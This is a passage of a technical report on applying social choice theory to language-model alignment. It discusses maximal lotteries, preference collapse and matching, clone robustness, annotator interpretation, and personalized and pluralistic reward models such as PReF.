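One objection is that people who ask the same question should get the same answer. Under a lottery, two users who ask whether a war was justified might get opposite verdicts, as might one user who asks twice. Maximal lotteries can produce this result whenever majority preferences form a cycle among the top responses. Experiments so far have used simulated people, existing ratings and AI judges, so they provide no evidence on whether users would tolerate inconsistent answers.

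The objection is weaker where the variation is superficial. Chatbots already vary their wording from one answer to the next, and a cycle among three paraphrases would only add to this variation. Halpern and colleagues suggest that drawing from a mixture can be particularly valuable in creative work, where people who use a model repeatedly may tire of its usual answers. Variation matters more when the answers recommend different actions. A patient who asks once about stopping a medicine receives only one draw, so fair probabilities do not help them.

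The problem would arise only when there is no Condorcet winner, since the lottery always gives the same answer when there is one. In the random-ranking model of Liu and colleagues, Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows, so the lottery would mix more than one response for nearly every prompt. Mixtures would be less common if opinions have more structure. A developer could also make the answers consistent by drawing once per prompt and keeping the result, but the choice within the cycle would again be arbitrary.

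### Majorities and minorities

The opposite complaint is that maximal lotteries don't mix enough. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses, one preferred by slightly more than half of people and the other by slightly less. Without a penalty, RLHF and NLHF both always give the slightly more popular response. If a few people change their minds, the model switches completely to the other.

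Munos and colleagues argued that NLHF reflects the diversity of preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, one type of person prefers y₂ to y₁, another prefers y₁ to y₃, and a third prefers y₃ to y₂, with each type indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, RLHF always chooses y₁, while the equilibrium is 35% y₁, 35% y₂ and 30% y₃. These probabilities change smoothly with the population, but only because the majorities form a cycle. They also don't measure each response's share of support, since the probability of y₃ always equals the proportion of the first type, which has no preference for or against y₃.

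A response's probability can even fall when a voter ranks it higher. If one of the 23 voters who ranked C, B, A moves A above B, A's margin over B grows from one vote to three, and A's probability falls from 3/11 (27%) to 3/13 (23%).

Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to be roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. No rule can guarantee any fixed degree of proportionality and also always choose a Condorcet winner. In the 55/45 example, such a rule would always choose A, which leaves B's supporters with nothing. Exact proportionality is also impossible with comparison data, because populations with different first choices can produce the same comparisons. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. The same is true if half ranks B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Proportionality would require splitting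 the probability evenly between A and C for the first population, but between B and C for the second.

Comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people who rank a response first, because that share cannot exceed the response's worst result against any rival. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the 55/45 example, the limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and zero for C, so the rule reproduces the first-place shares exactly. They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, measuring proportionality by the lowest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first places. The films chosen by RLHF and NLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78% and 77% of the time, but both methods scored zero on proportionality. The new rule scored 0.49, but its films won only 60% of the time. When they trained a three-billion-parameter language model on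 preferences about expertise and style, with GPT-4.1 supplying the comparisons, the trade-off between proportionality and win rate was much smaller and noisier.

Another response to the problem is to serve different lotteries to different groups. NLHF's welfare guarantee covers only the population as a whole, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They give an algorithm that achieves the same bound D(η) for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In a test using human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, versus 1.28 for NLHF. The system has to know which groups a user belongs to, so this is a step toward personalization.

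### Preference collapse and matching the spread of opinion

Strong optimization can remove variety from a model's responses even if the reward model represents opinion perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. If 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% the other, a model trained only to maximize reward will give the first response every time. The paper cites work by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

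The usual penalty for departing from the starting model does not solve this, because it pulls the trained model toward the starting model's response probabilities, not toward the annotators' preferences. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer the first of two responses, but the starting model writes it 90% of the time. The trained model then writes that response 79% of the time with a penalty weight β of 1, and 0.2% of the time with a β of 0.1. An intermediate value would give 30% for this prompt but miss the target on others.

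Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for unlikely responses, −log π(y | x). The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so the model's answers reproduce a 51-to-49 split among annotators. They call this preference matching. This formula gives some probability to every string of characters, including gibberish, so their practical version covers only responses that resemble natural language. In tests with two language models, the new method reduced the divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model by 29% and 41%. This measures how well the method reaches its own target, not whether people like the results.

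In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues turn the idea into three axioms for rules that return a distribution. Preference matching requires the model to reproduce the annotators' split whenever a Bradley-Terry model fits their choices. Preference equivalence requires equal probabilities for responses in symmetrical positions, such as the three in Condorcet's cycle. Reward modeling satisfies both axioms if the policy is proportional to exp(r), but it fails the third, group preference matching. This axiom divides the annotators into groups whose choices each fit a Bradley-Terry model, and requires the average of the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. Xiao and colleagues prove that this average does not depend on how one divides the annotators. In the 55/45 example, the average is 55% A and 45% B. They suggest approximating it by each response's share of first places,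 which amounts to following a randomly drawn annotator.

Adjusting NLHF cannot provide both preference matching and majority rule. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth transformation of the preferences used as payoffs makes the game produce exact preference matching.

Matching is fairer in one respect, since a minority of 30% gets its preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never. But the model's answer doesn't depend on who is asking, so members of the majority often get the minority's answer. With a 70-to-30 split, a random user gets their preferred answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, compared with 70% if the model always gives the majority's answer. Matching also reproduces mistakes. If 20% of annotators get a question about drug interactions wrong, a matching model will give the wrong answer to one patient in five, whereas the maximal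 lottery will always give the right one. A developer who wants to match differences in taste but not errors of fact needs to know which kind of disagreement the labels contain.

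## The view that generated text is not a social state

Score-based rules and maximal lotteries both assume that it makes sense to rank responses collectively. A more basic objection is that it does not, because Arrow designed his theory for social states and a chatbot's answer is too unlike one. On this view, even a well-behaved aggregation rule cannot establish which answer the model should give.

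Nobody seems to have published the full argument that generated text is not a social state. Halpern (2025) defends a mild version in *New Paradigms in Social Choice*, writing that alignment closely resembles classical aggregation but often falls outside the traditional frameworks, partly because people judge only a tiny fraction of the alternatives. Halpern proposes building new frameworks. An and Du insist that the equivalence between alignment and social choice is "not merely rhetorical", since known faults of voting rules reappear in trained models. The stronger argument combines five claims from different sources: different users can get different responses, responses don't come from a fixed list, telling them apart requires a judgment about meaning, annotators may read the same text differently, and each comparison mixes tastes with beliefs and moral views. Several of the researchers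 behind these claims work within social choice theory and would probably reject the conclusion.

### One society, many conversations

Social states are mutually exclusive, but a chatbot can give Anna a blunt answer and Ben a gentle one at the same moment. This argument is mainly a reconstruction from Arrow's definition of a social state. The nearest published statement is in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), where Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that aggregation conflicts with the many uses people have for AI. They would rather have many systems, each following norms that suit its role.

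The observation is correct, but it shows only that a single response is not a social state. Arrow's social states list what every individual consumes, so two people can eat different bread in the same social state. For a chatbot, the counterpart is an assignment of a response to each user, like the three options for Anna and Ben in the chatbot version of Sen's paradox. With ten users and three possible responses to a prompt, there are 3^10, or 59,049, assignments. The assignments are mutually exclusive, so the theory applies to them.

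In ordinary RLHF, a developer trains one model to give everyone the same response, and so considers only three of the 59,049 assignments. If each user cares only about their own response, the assignment that gives all ten their favorites is at least as good for everyone as any other, so there is no conflict for a rule to resolve. Much of the disagreement that RLHF has to settle would then come from the decision to give everyone the same response. Whether users care only about their own responses and whether the model itself is a choice that everyone shares are separate disputes.

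A practical difficulty remains because annotators compare single responses and never see whole assignments or policies. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) describe a text generator as a lottery over everything it might write. They point out that preferences between single texts don't determine a preference between two such lotteries without further assumptions. A system that wins most comparisons may still be worse if it occasionally fails disastrously. Other properties don't show up in any single response. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to give men and women the same career advice cannot tell from one answer whether it does.

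Ethayarajh and Jurafsky first had annotators rate single stories by several sizes of GPT-3 from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings. They expected five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one, but the averages recovered only two. They then asked annotators who had read stories from two systems how likely they were to prefer one system to the other, which recovered all five. This suggests that people can judge a system more directly than developers usually ask them to, although the experiment compared this method with ratings, not with the pairwise choices used in RLHF.

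### Alternatives without a list

An election has a list of candidates before anyone votes. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare this setting with RLHF point by point.

| | Standard voting theory | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | An unlimited but structured space, of which people see samples |
| Input | Each voter usually ranks every alternative | Each annotator compares a few pairs, and annotators may not represent the population |
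| Output | One winner or a short list of winners | A score for any response, including ones that nobody has judged |
| Evaluation | Axioms or lost welfare, for these voters and these alternatives | How well the score or the trained model does on all possible prompts and responses |

Dai and Fleisig do not conclude that social choice theory is irrelevant. They divide the developer's task into deciding how to combine preferences and extending the result to new texts, and they complain that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on the second. They define an alternative as a prompt together with a response, because the reward model has to score any such pair. As in linear social choice, a person with weights θ scores an alternative with features a as θ · a. They treat the people as a sample from a population instead of a fixed electorate.

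The axioms then need new wording. Unanimity becomes the requirement that if everyone in the population, including people who were not surveyed, values a above a′ by more than a margin ε, then the collective score of a must also exceed that of a′ by more than ε. Some axioms lose their point, such as a ban on ties, which matters little when the aim is to score responses rather than elect one. Dai and Fleisig also consider insincere voting a less pressing concern when there are very many alternatives.

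However, translating an axiom can change its meaning. Their version of the Condorcet condition requires a to score higher than a′ when the average of θ · (a − a′) over the population is greater than ε. This average can disagree with the majority, although they say it captures majority preference. Suppose 60% of people value a above a′ by one point and the other 40% value a′ above a by two. The average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so if ε is less than 0.2, the condition requires a′ to score higher, even though most people prefer a. The new condition is a welfare criterion that depends on how strongly people feel, which the original condition excludes by design.

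Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a simpler reply to the claim that responses are unlimited. If a developer caps the length of a response, the possible responses form a finite set, and a language model is a rule that assigns probabilities to its members. Arrow's theorem applies to any finite set of three or more alternatives, and every finite set has a maximal lottery, so both results hold for capped responses. But with 100,000 possible tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), there are 10^500 strings of 100 tokens. Annotators will never see more than a tiny fraction of them, so the cap does not help extend their judgments to the rest.

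Dependence on the prompt is a limited problem, because ordinary training does not require responses to different prompts to be comparable. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. Dai and Fleisig do assume that all prompt-response pairs are comparable, although no annotator has to compare a poem written for one prompt with tax advice written for another.

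The theory therefore has to be extended to handle the missing list, and researchers have partly done this. Qiu's theorems cover samples of people and prompts, and the work on linear scores covers responses that no annotator has judged. The position paper *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) treats text as an opportunity for the field and proposes building language-processing tools into collective decisions. These extensions don't settle how to count the responses. Under a rule like the Borda count, the result depends on which responses are in the sample, and the model supplies them.

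### When two responses are the same alternative

Candidates for office are separate people and easy to count, but a language model can word the same answer in hundreds of ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, which appear with different phrasing, order or length. Social choice theorists call these near-duplicates clones. The number of clones of each answer in the data depends on sampling and filtering as much as on anyone's preferences.

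In the 55/45 example, 55% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Suppose the sample contains several paraphrases of A. Annotators are indifferent among them, so a comparison between any two counts as half a win for each.

| Paraphrases of A | Borda score of each | Borda score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.725 |
| 8 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
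| 9 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| 50 | 0.502 | 0.461 |

With nine paraphrases of A, A overtakes B, although no annotator has changed their mind. B scored high because it beat C every time. Each paraphrase of A adds a comparison in which B gets only 45%, so B's wins over C count for less. Nine paraphrases of B and only one version of A would also put A ahead, so B's supporters could not help B by rewording it.

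The fitted scores change in the same way, from a lead of 0.53 for B to a deficit of 0.02. If the starting model writes each response in the sample equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained model gives answer B 99.5% of the time with one version of A. With nine versions, it gives some version of A 91% of the time. The paraphrases affect this result through both the scores and the starting model, which already expresses A in nine of its eleven responses.

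Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define the property that is missing. Let r be the scores learned from a set of responses and r′ the scores learned after adding a response y′ that lies within a distance ε of some existing response y. A method is robust to approximate clones if for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 small enough to guarantee that

|r′(y) − r′(y′)| ≤ δ, and |r′(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ for every response z in the original set.

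The definition requires that near-duplicates get nearly the same score and that adding one barely changes any other score. It assumes that the data reflect the population's true preferences, because a duplicate may supply useful information when data are sparse.

Bradley-Terry training fails this test even for exact copies. In a counterexample by Procaccia and colleagues, three groups of annotators make noisy choices among responses a, b and c. The sum of each response's win rates, counting a comparison with itself as one half, is 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding a copy of c, the response with the lowest sum, changes the winner from a to b. Because b wins 64% of its comparisons with c and a wins only 45%, b's sum rises to 2.14 and a's to 2.04. Making ε smaller cannot help, since the copy is at distance zero from the original.

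Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses in crowded regions. They represent each response as a point in a space S of possible responses, and its weight w(y) is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in the sample. In the training loss, they multiply the term for each pair of responses by w(y) · w(y′). If S is a square and three responses sit at its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to one of the outer two reduces the weights of the other outer response and the middle one only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the close pair shares the remaining 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's opinion changes gradually with distance. The method ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which each rival counts in proportion to its weight.

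If A, B and C each occupy a third of the space in the 55/45 example, the nine paraphrases share A's third. The weighted scores are then 0.65 for B and 0.53 for each version of A, so B wins again, however many paraphrases there are. But if A's region fills more than 80% of the space and B and C split the rest, A wins even with a single version. The unweighted count has the same threshold, since eight of ten responses is also 80%. The weights stop the outcome from depending on how often the model wrote each answer, but make it depend on how much of the space each answer occupies, which also has no obvious connection with what people want.

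Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the method with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, adding clones changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weights, adding clones hardly changed the scores. They present this as a demonstration built to show the problem and leave open how common clones are in real datasets.

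The repair requires a measure of how similar two responses are. Developers usually get one from an embedding, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that related texts lie close together. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that this closeness is a poor guide to agreement. One participant in the paper's data wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A common embedding model gave this statement a similarity of 0.87 to a copy with the position reversed, and 0.82 to a differently worded statement of the same opinion. In 875 cases built like this one, four standard models placed the statement that shared the opinion closer 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of the time.

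On ordinary statements from online deliberations, the same models correctly predicted which of two statements a person would favor 58% to 65% of the time. Blair and colleagues infer that the models succeed mostly because people who agree tend to use similar words. Retraining a model on artificial cases that separate opinion from wording improved its predictions on 11 datasets. When people had already voted on statements about a topic, fitting the distances to those votes worked even better.

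If an embedding treats "legal" and "illegal" as near-copies, the weighted method will make opposite opinions share one weight, and the assumption that opinions change gradually with distance will fail. Fitting the distances to votes avoids this, but then people's preferences help decide what counts as one alternative before anyone aggregates their preferences among the alternatives. People may also disagree about whether two expressions mean the same thing. Some readers take "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant" as two names for the same thing, while for others the dispute is entirely about which term to use. Social choice theory can handle a simple form of this disagreement. In *Vocabulary aggregation*, LiCalzi and Yasar (2026) treat a vocabulary as a way of dividing a set of things among words, and study rules for combining people's vocabularies into a collective one. These rules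 assume that the things lie in a single order, as colors do in a spectrum, and that each word covers an unbroken stretch of it, but the meanings of whole responses have no such order.

Voting theory has another definition of clones that does not depend on meaning. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Some rules, including instant runoff, are immune to clones in this sense, and exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, which selects A in the 55/45 example however many paraphrases there are. The need to judge whether responses are the same is therefore an objection to rules that average over rivals, as RLHF does, but not to aggregation in general. In practice, though, the judgment is hard to avoid. The definition requires full rankings, which developers rarely have, and two paraphrases are no longer clones if even one annotator ranks another response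 between them. Someone therefore has to choose a measure of similarity to use in place of the missing rankings.

### What the annotator read

Two people may interpret the same response differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a user who feels bad about the political situation in the Middle East and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot suggests doing whatever makes the user feel better. Most readers will think of something like talking to a friend, but the words also cover bullying colleagues or harassing strangers online. The context and the assumptions that speaker and listener share rule these out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the example to explain how conversation works, and this report extends it to aggregation.

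Let m(i, y) be what annotator i takes response y to mean. The annotator prefers y to y′ when m(i, y) seems better than m(i, y′). Suppose two annotators rank meanings identically, with friendly encouragement above a list of charities and the list above permission to be cruel. If one reads a response as encouragement and the other reads it as permission, they will label it differently against the list, even though they have the same preferences over meanings.

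Agreement can also be misleading. A response might praise a politician in terms that supporters read as sincere and opponents read as sarcastic. If both groups prefer it to a neutral summary, unanimity requires the collective ranking to put it higher, even though each group would reject it if they read it the way the other does.

Annotators also have to interpret the question they are asked. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, sort alignment datasets by how precisely they define the qualities annotators judge. Some developers write detailed definitions and treat departures from them as errors. Others leave the terms open, as an Anthropic team did when it let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Detailed definitions reduce the variation in readings, but annotators who follow them are applying the developer's definition of harm, so their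 labels are no longer votes on what harm is.

In elections too, two people may support the same candidate because one expects her to raise taxes and the other expects her to cut them. Voting theory can ignore this because the same person takes office whatever the voters had in mind. A similar defense works for text if the alternatives are the words themselves. If annotators read a text praising a politician in two different ways and both groups like it, users will presumably read it in the same two ways, so it will please both groups of users as well. The chatbot then gives people what they chose, though one may dislike that it appeals to everyone through ambiguity.

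This defense requires annotators to read as users do, but they often can't because they don't know the user's circumstances, tone or history. The defense also covers only the responses that people have judged. A reward model must use those judgments to score new responses, whereas an election doesn't use the votes for one candidate to estimate another's popularity. If many annotators reject the reply about feeling better because it seems to permit cruelty, the model may learn to give low scores to all warm, open-ended replies. Different readings are therefore most harmful when a model extends judgments to new texts. Developers could reduce the problem by showing annotators more context, or by asking them what they think a response recommends before they compare it with another. Either would give an aggregation rule better input without requiring a different theory.

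### Tastes, facts and moral judgments

Annotators who read two responses in the same way can still choose one for different kinds of reasons. Suppose three people prefer an answer that recommends an herbal remedy to one that recommends seeing a doctor. The first likes its brevity. The second wrongly believes that the remedy is safe to combine with blood thinners. The third thinks that adults should treat themselves as they see fit. A warning about the interaction might change only the second person's mind, but the data contain three identical votes.

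Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this to the concept of preference, which they call "thin" because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. The values that guide people's choices are mostly thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Judging whether an answer was helpful, for example, requires working out what the person was trying to do and whether the answer served that aim. They propose modeling human decisions in three stages, of which RLHF records only the last: a person evaluates the options under each relevant value, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides.

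The middle stage may fail because some values have no common scale. Suppose an annotator cannot say whether a frank answer is better than a kind one. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the frank answer would make it better than the kind one. But an annotator who cannot weigh honesty against kindness may still be undecided after the improvement. Scores cannot represent this, because if the two original answers score the same, the improved answer must score higher than both. Arrow's framework also excludes such cases, because it requires everyone to either prefer one of any two alternatives or rank them equally. Pairwise labels conceal these cases when annotators have to pick an answer even if they are undecided.

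Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. They argue that rankings also make moral disagreements look like differences in taste. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because abuse drives people out of the debate. The two groups could argue about these reasons and perhaps revise their positions, but a preference profile omits the reasons. They want AI systems to use structured representations of values and of what justifies them, but concede that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

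Arrow meant people's preferences to reflect both their tastes and their moral views, so he would not have regarded that mixture as a defect. Factual error is harder to fit into his framework. His social states are complete descriptions, so people cannot be mistaken about what an alternative contains, but a response often makes claims that the reader cannot check. Economists speak of "spurious unanimity" when people agree on an option only because their different factual beliefs each favor it, and many doubt that a collective decision has to respect such agreement.

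Conitzer and colleagues list social choice methods for combining other kinds of input, including grades, approvals, judgments about propositions, and probabilities. A developer could ask annotators how likely the remedy is to be safe, whether the answer should defer to the user's choice, and which style they prefer, and then treat each kind of answer differently. Evidence or expert knowledge could replace the vote on the factual question of safety. The mixture of reasons behind annotators' choices is therefore a serious objection to using pairwise comparisons as the only data, but not to most of social choice theory.

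The separation will never be complete. Whether a joke is cruel depends partly on facts about its target and partly on what one finds objectionable, and people who do not share the concept of cruelty may be unable to apply it consistently. Combining separate verdicts can also produce contradictions, as in the earlier example of majority votes on safety and helpfulness. Somebody then has to decide which verdicts take priority.

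### Norms of conversation as an alternative standard

If counting preferences is a poor way to judge text, judging it requires another standard, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look for in the purpose of conversation. They start from the philosophy of language, which distinguishes several kinds of utterance, each with its own conditions for success. An assertion should match the facts. Advice should point to a suitable means to an end that the listener has reason to pursue. A promise is good only if the speaker keeps it. An expression of feeling presupposes someone who has the feeling, and a declaration, such as a declaration of war, requires authority. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that there is unlikely to be a "single evaluative yardstick" for everything a chatbot writes.

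This standard can conflict with what annotators prefer. A user might enjoy a chatbot that says it is angry on their behalf, or that promises to help if their bicycle breaks down. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of both, because a chatbot may have no feelings to express and no way to keep the promise. Popularity also has no bearing on whether an assertion is true, such as an answer to a user's question about the weather in London.

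Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice to their conditions for each kind of utterance. A speaker should give as much information as the conversation needs and not much more, say only what is true and supported by evidence, stay relevant, and be clear. What these maxims require varies with the setting, so a simplification that would be wrong in a research paper may be right in a school textbook. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore describe further ideals for particular kinds of discussion, such as accuracy and coherence in science and civility in democratic debate.

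These norms explain why some popular responses are bad, which a count of preferences cannot do. They also fit the point that a chatbot takes part in many separate conversations, since each one can have its own purpose. But they leave much undecided. In science, for example, the ideals of simplicity and accuracy can conflict, because a simple equation may be easier to grasp while a complicated one may fit the data better. It is even harder to settle what civility requires, since some hierarchical societies demand displays of deference as good manners. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel respond by looking past such conventions to the respect and tolerance that civility should express, but that is a moral position, which people who value the hierarchy will reject. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also acknowledge that their analysis draws on English-speaking philosophy and linguistics, so other traditions might produce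 different norms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt much of this approach. They want an AI system to meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, whether or not doing so satisfies the most preferences. To set these standards, they favor contractualist methods, in which the people affected look for terms that all of them can accept. A group that negotiates the standards for a medical chatbot still has to reach a collective decision, but it now chooses among a small number of proposed norms. Everyone can read these norms in full, and only one set of them will govern the chatbot. In both respects, the norms resemble Arrow's social states much more closely than the responses do.

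## The view that models should adapt to each user

A chatbot can give different people different responses, so a developer might avoid much of the aggregation problem by not aggregating. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Training on pooled preferences fits the model to an "average user" who resembles no actual person. Suppose 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats. A model that follows the majority serves the 40% badly, and the problem grows when people differ in several ways at once. With a 60% majority on each of five unrelated questions of style, only about 8% of users (0.6^5) are in the majority on all five. Real preferences are often correlated, so the true share may well be higher.

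Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps some people and harms nobody. The 40% who want caveats get them, while the other 60% keep their direct answers. This assumes that the system can infer what each user wants, and that users don't mind what other people's chatbots write.

The proposal is for bounded personalization, in which style, tone, length, format and level of expertise can vary freely because they mainly affect the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the protection of third parties stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics, sensitive content and vulnerable users fall in between. In these cases, a model may adapt only if users can see and correct what it has inferred about them, and if other safeguards keep it from reinforcing harmful patterns. For example, a user who likes short answers and believes that vaccines cause autism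 would get short answers with the same facts as everyone else.

### Ways to personalize a model

The simplest method is to describe the user's preferences in the prompt, which requires no training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) found in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that a longer description isn't always better. They turned 152 Americans' answers to a 57-item questionnaire into individual profiles of 19 values, such as achievement and tolerance. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model then answered requests for advice in which two values conflicted. Another model rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared the order of these ratings with the order in the user's profile.

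| Method | Rank correlation with the user's profile |
|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus adapters | 0.52 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained an adapter for each value rather than for each user, so a new user needs only to fill in a questionnaire. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes the behavior of an otherwise frozen model. The selected-values prompt used the two values that mattered most for the question and the user, along with any relevant values that the user cared little about. Human readers noticed less of a difference than the correlations might suggest. On a six-point scale, they rated the targeted values 4.44 in ordinary responses and 4.62 in responses to the selected-values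 prompt.

Other methods learn from a user's choices between responses. A developer could train a separate reward model for each person, but few people would supply enough comparisons. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes several ways to share data between users, such as giving one reward model the user's identity as an extra input, or using an encoder to condense a user's past choices into a list of numbers, often called a user embedding. *LoRe* (2025) instead learns a few reward functions from everyone's data and combines them with different weights for each person.

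### Learning one user's weights

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* uses the same idea of shared rewards with personal weights. In this method, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call PReF, the score that user i gives response y to prompt x is

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 · φ₁(x, y) + λ_i2 · φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_iJ · φ_J(x, y)

In PReF, the base rewards φ are the same for all users, but each user has their own weights λ. Suppose the base rewards measure brevity and formality, response A scores 2 and 0 on them, and response B scores 0 and 1. Anna's weights are 1 and 0.5, so she values A at 2 and B at 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will choose A 82% of the time. Ben's weights are −0.5 and 1, so he values A at −1 and B at 1, and the formula predicts that he will choose A 12% of the time. Linear social choice also gives each annotator personal weights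 but then replaces them with one collective set, whereas PReF keeps each user's weights separate.

Training PReF requires data in which many people judge the same pairs of responses. Their choices form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. PReF first finds the few patterns that best reproduce this table, then adjusts the base rewards and the users' weights together to make the choices as probable as possible. For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed, so the system learns only a handful of weights.

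It learns them quickly by choosing informative questions. Let d be the difference between two responses' base rewards. PReF looks for the pair that maximizes

dᵀ H⁻¹ d, where H = Σ σ′(λ · d_s) · d_s d_sᵀ + c · I

The sum covers the questions already asked, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, I is the identity matrix, and c is a small constant. H measures how much the earlier answers revealed about each combination of weights. The slope is largest when a choice is hard to predict, so answers that the system could have guessed add little to H. If Ben has answered several questions about length and none about formality, the next pair will differ in formality. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The system can then generate several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest personal score, without retraining the language model.

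Few datasets have many people judging the same pair, so most of the training data were synthetic. In one dataset, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as preferring long or short answers. PReF's responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after five choices by a new simulated user, and 85% of the time after 20. A method based on user embeddings reached 78% and 80%. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

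PReF also did better than people's own descriptions of what they wanted. The users in this test were based on PRISM, a collection of about 1,500 people's judgments of chatbot answers, although a language model supplied many of the preferences. When the prompt included the instructions that participants wrote, the response beat an ordinary one 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses did so 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten.

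In the most important test, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices, from which PReF learned their weights. Each then made 15 more choices between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalized version of it. They preferred the personalized version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is good evidence that asking users a few questions can lead to better answers than the default, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from individual differences, because the volunteers did not compare their answers with ones tailored to somebody else. Some of the changes may have been ones that most people like.

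### Options between one model and one per user

There are options besides personalization and a single collective answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect a variety of views.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable |
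| Steerable | Answers from a chosen viewpoint | Which viewpoints are available |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population would | Which population to match |

The first, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the main positions instead of choosing one. This suits requests for advice, but it requires a long answer. If the window is badly drawn, the answer creates false balance by presenting a fringe view as a serious rival to an established one.

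A steerable model could answer a question from a chosen perspective, such as a Buddhist's or a utilitarian's. This lets people customize the model, but broad labels invite stereotypes, since Buddhists disagree with each other about eating meat. A distributional model would condemn meat-eating as often as people in the chosen population do. Researchers can use it to try out a survey before paying for real respondents. But when people use it for advice, it repeats harmful opinions as well as common mistakes, which preference matching also repeats.

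A developer can support all three with a small set of reward models, according to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. Their method does not need to know who made which judgment. It gives the reward models r₁ to r_k weights α₁ to α_k that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score y above y′ equals the share of annotators who prefer y. The error is the average, over prompts and pairs, of

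(Σ α_j · 1[r_j(x, y) > r_j(x, y′)] − P(y ≻ y′))²

where 1[…] equals one if the inequality holds and zero otherwise.

In the 55/45 example, two reward models together match every comparison exactly. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.45. The best single ranking, by contrast, has an error of 0.135. Three reward models with equal weights can also match the comparisons in Condorcet's cycle, since each can follow one of the three voters.

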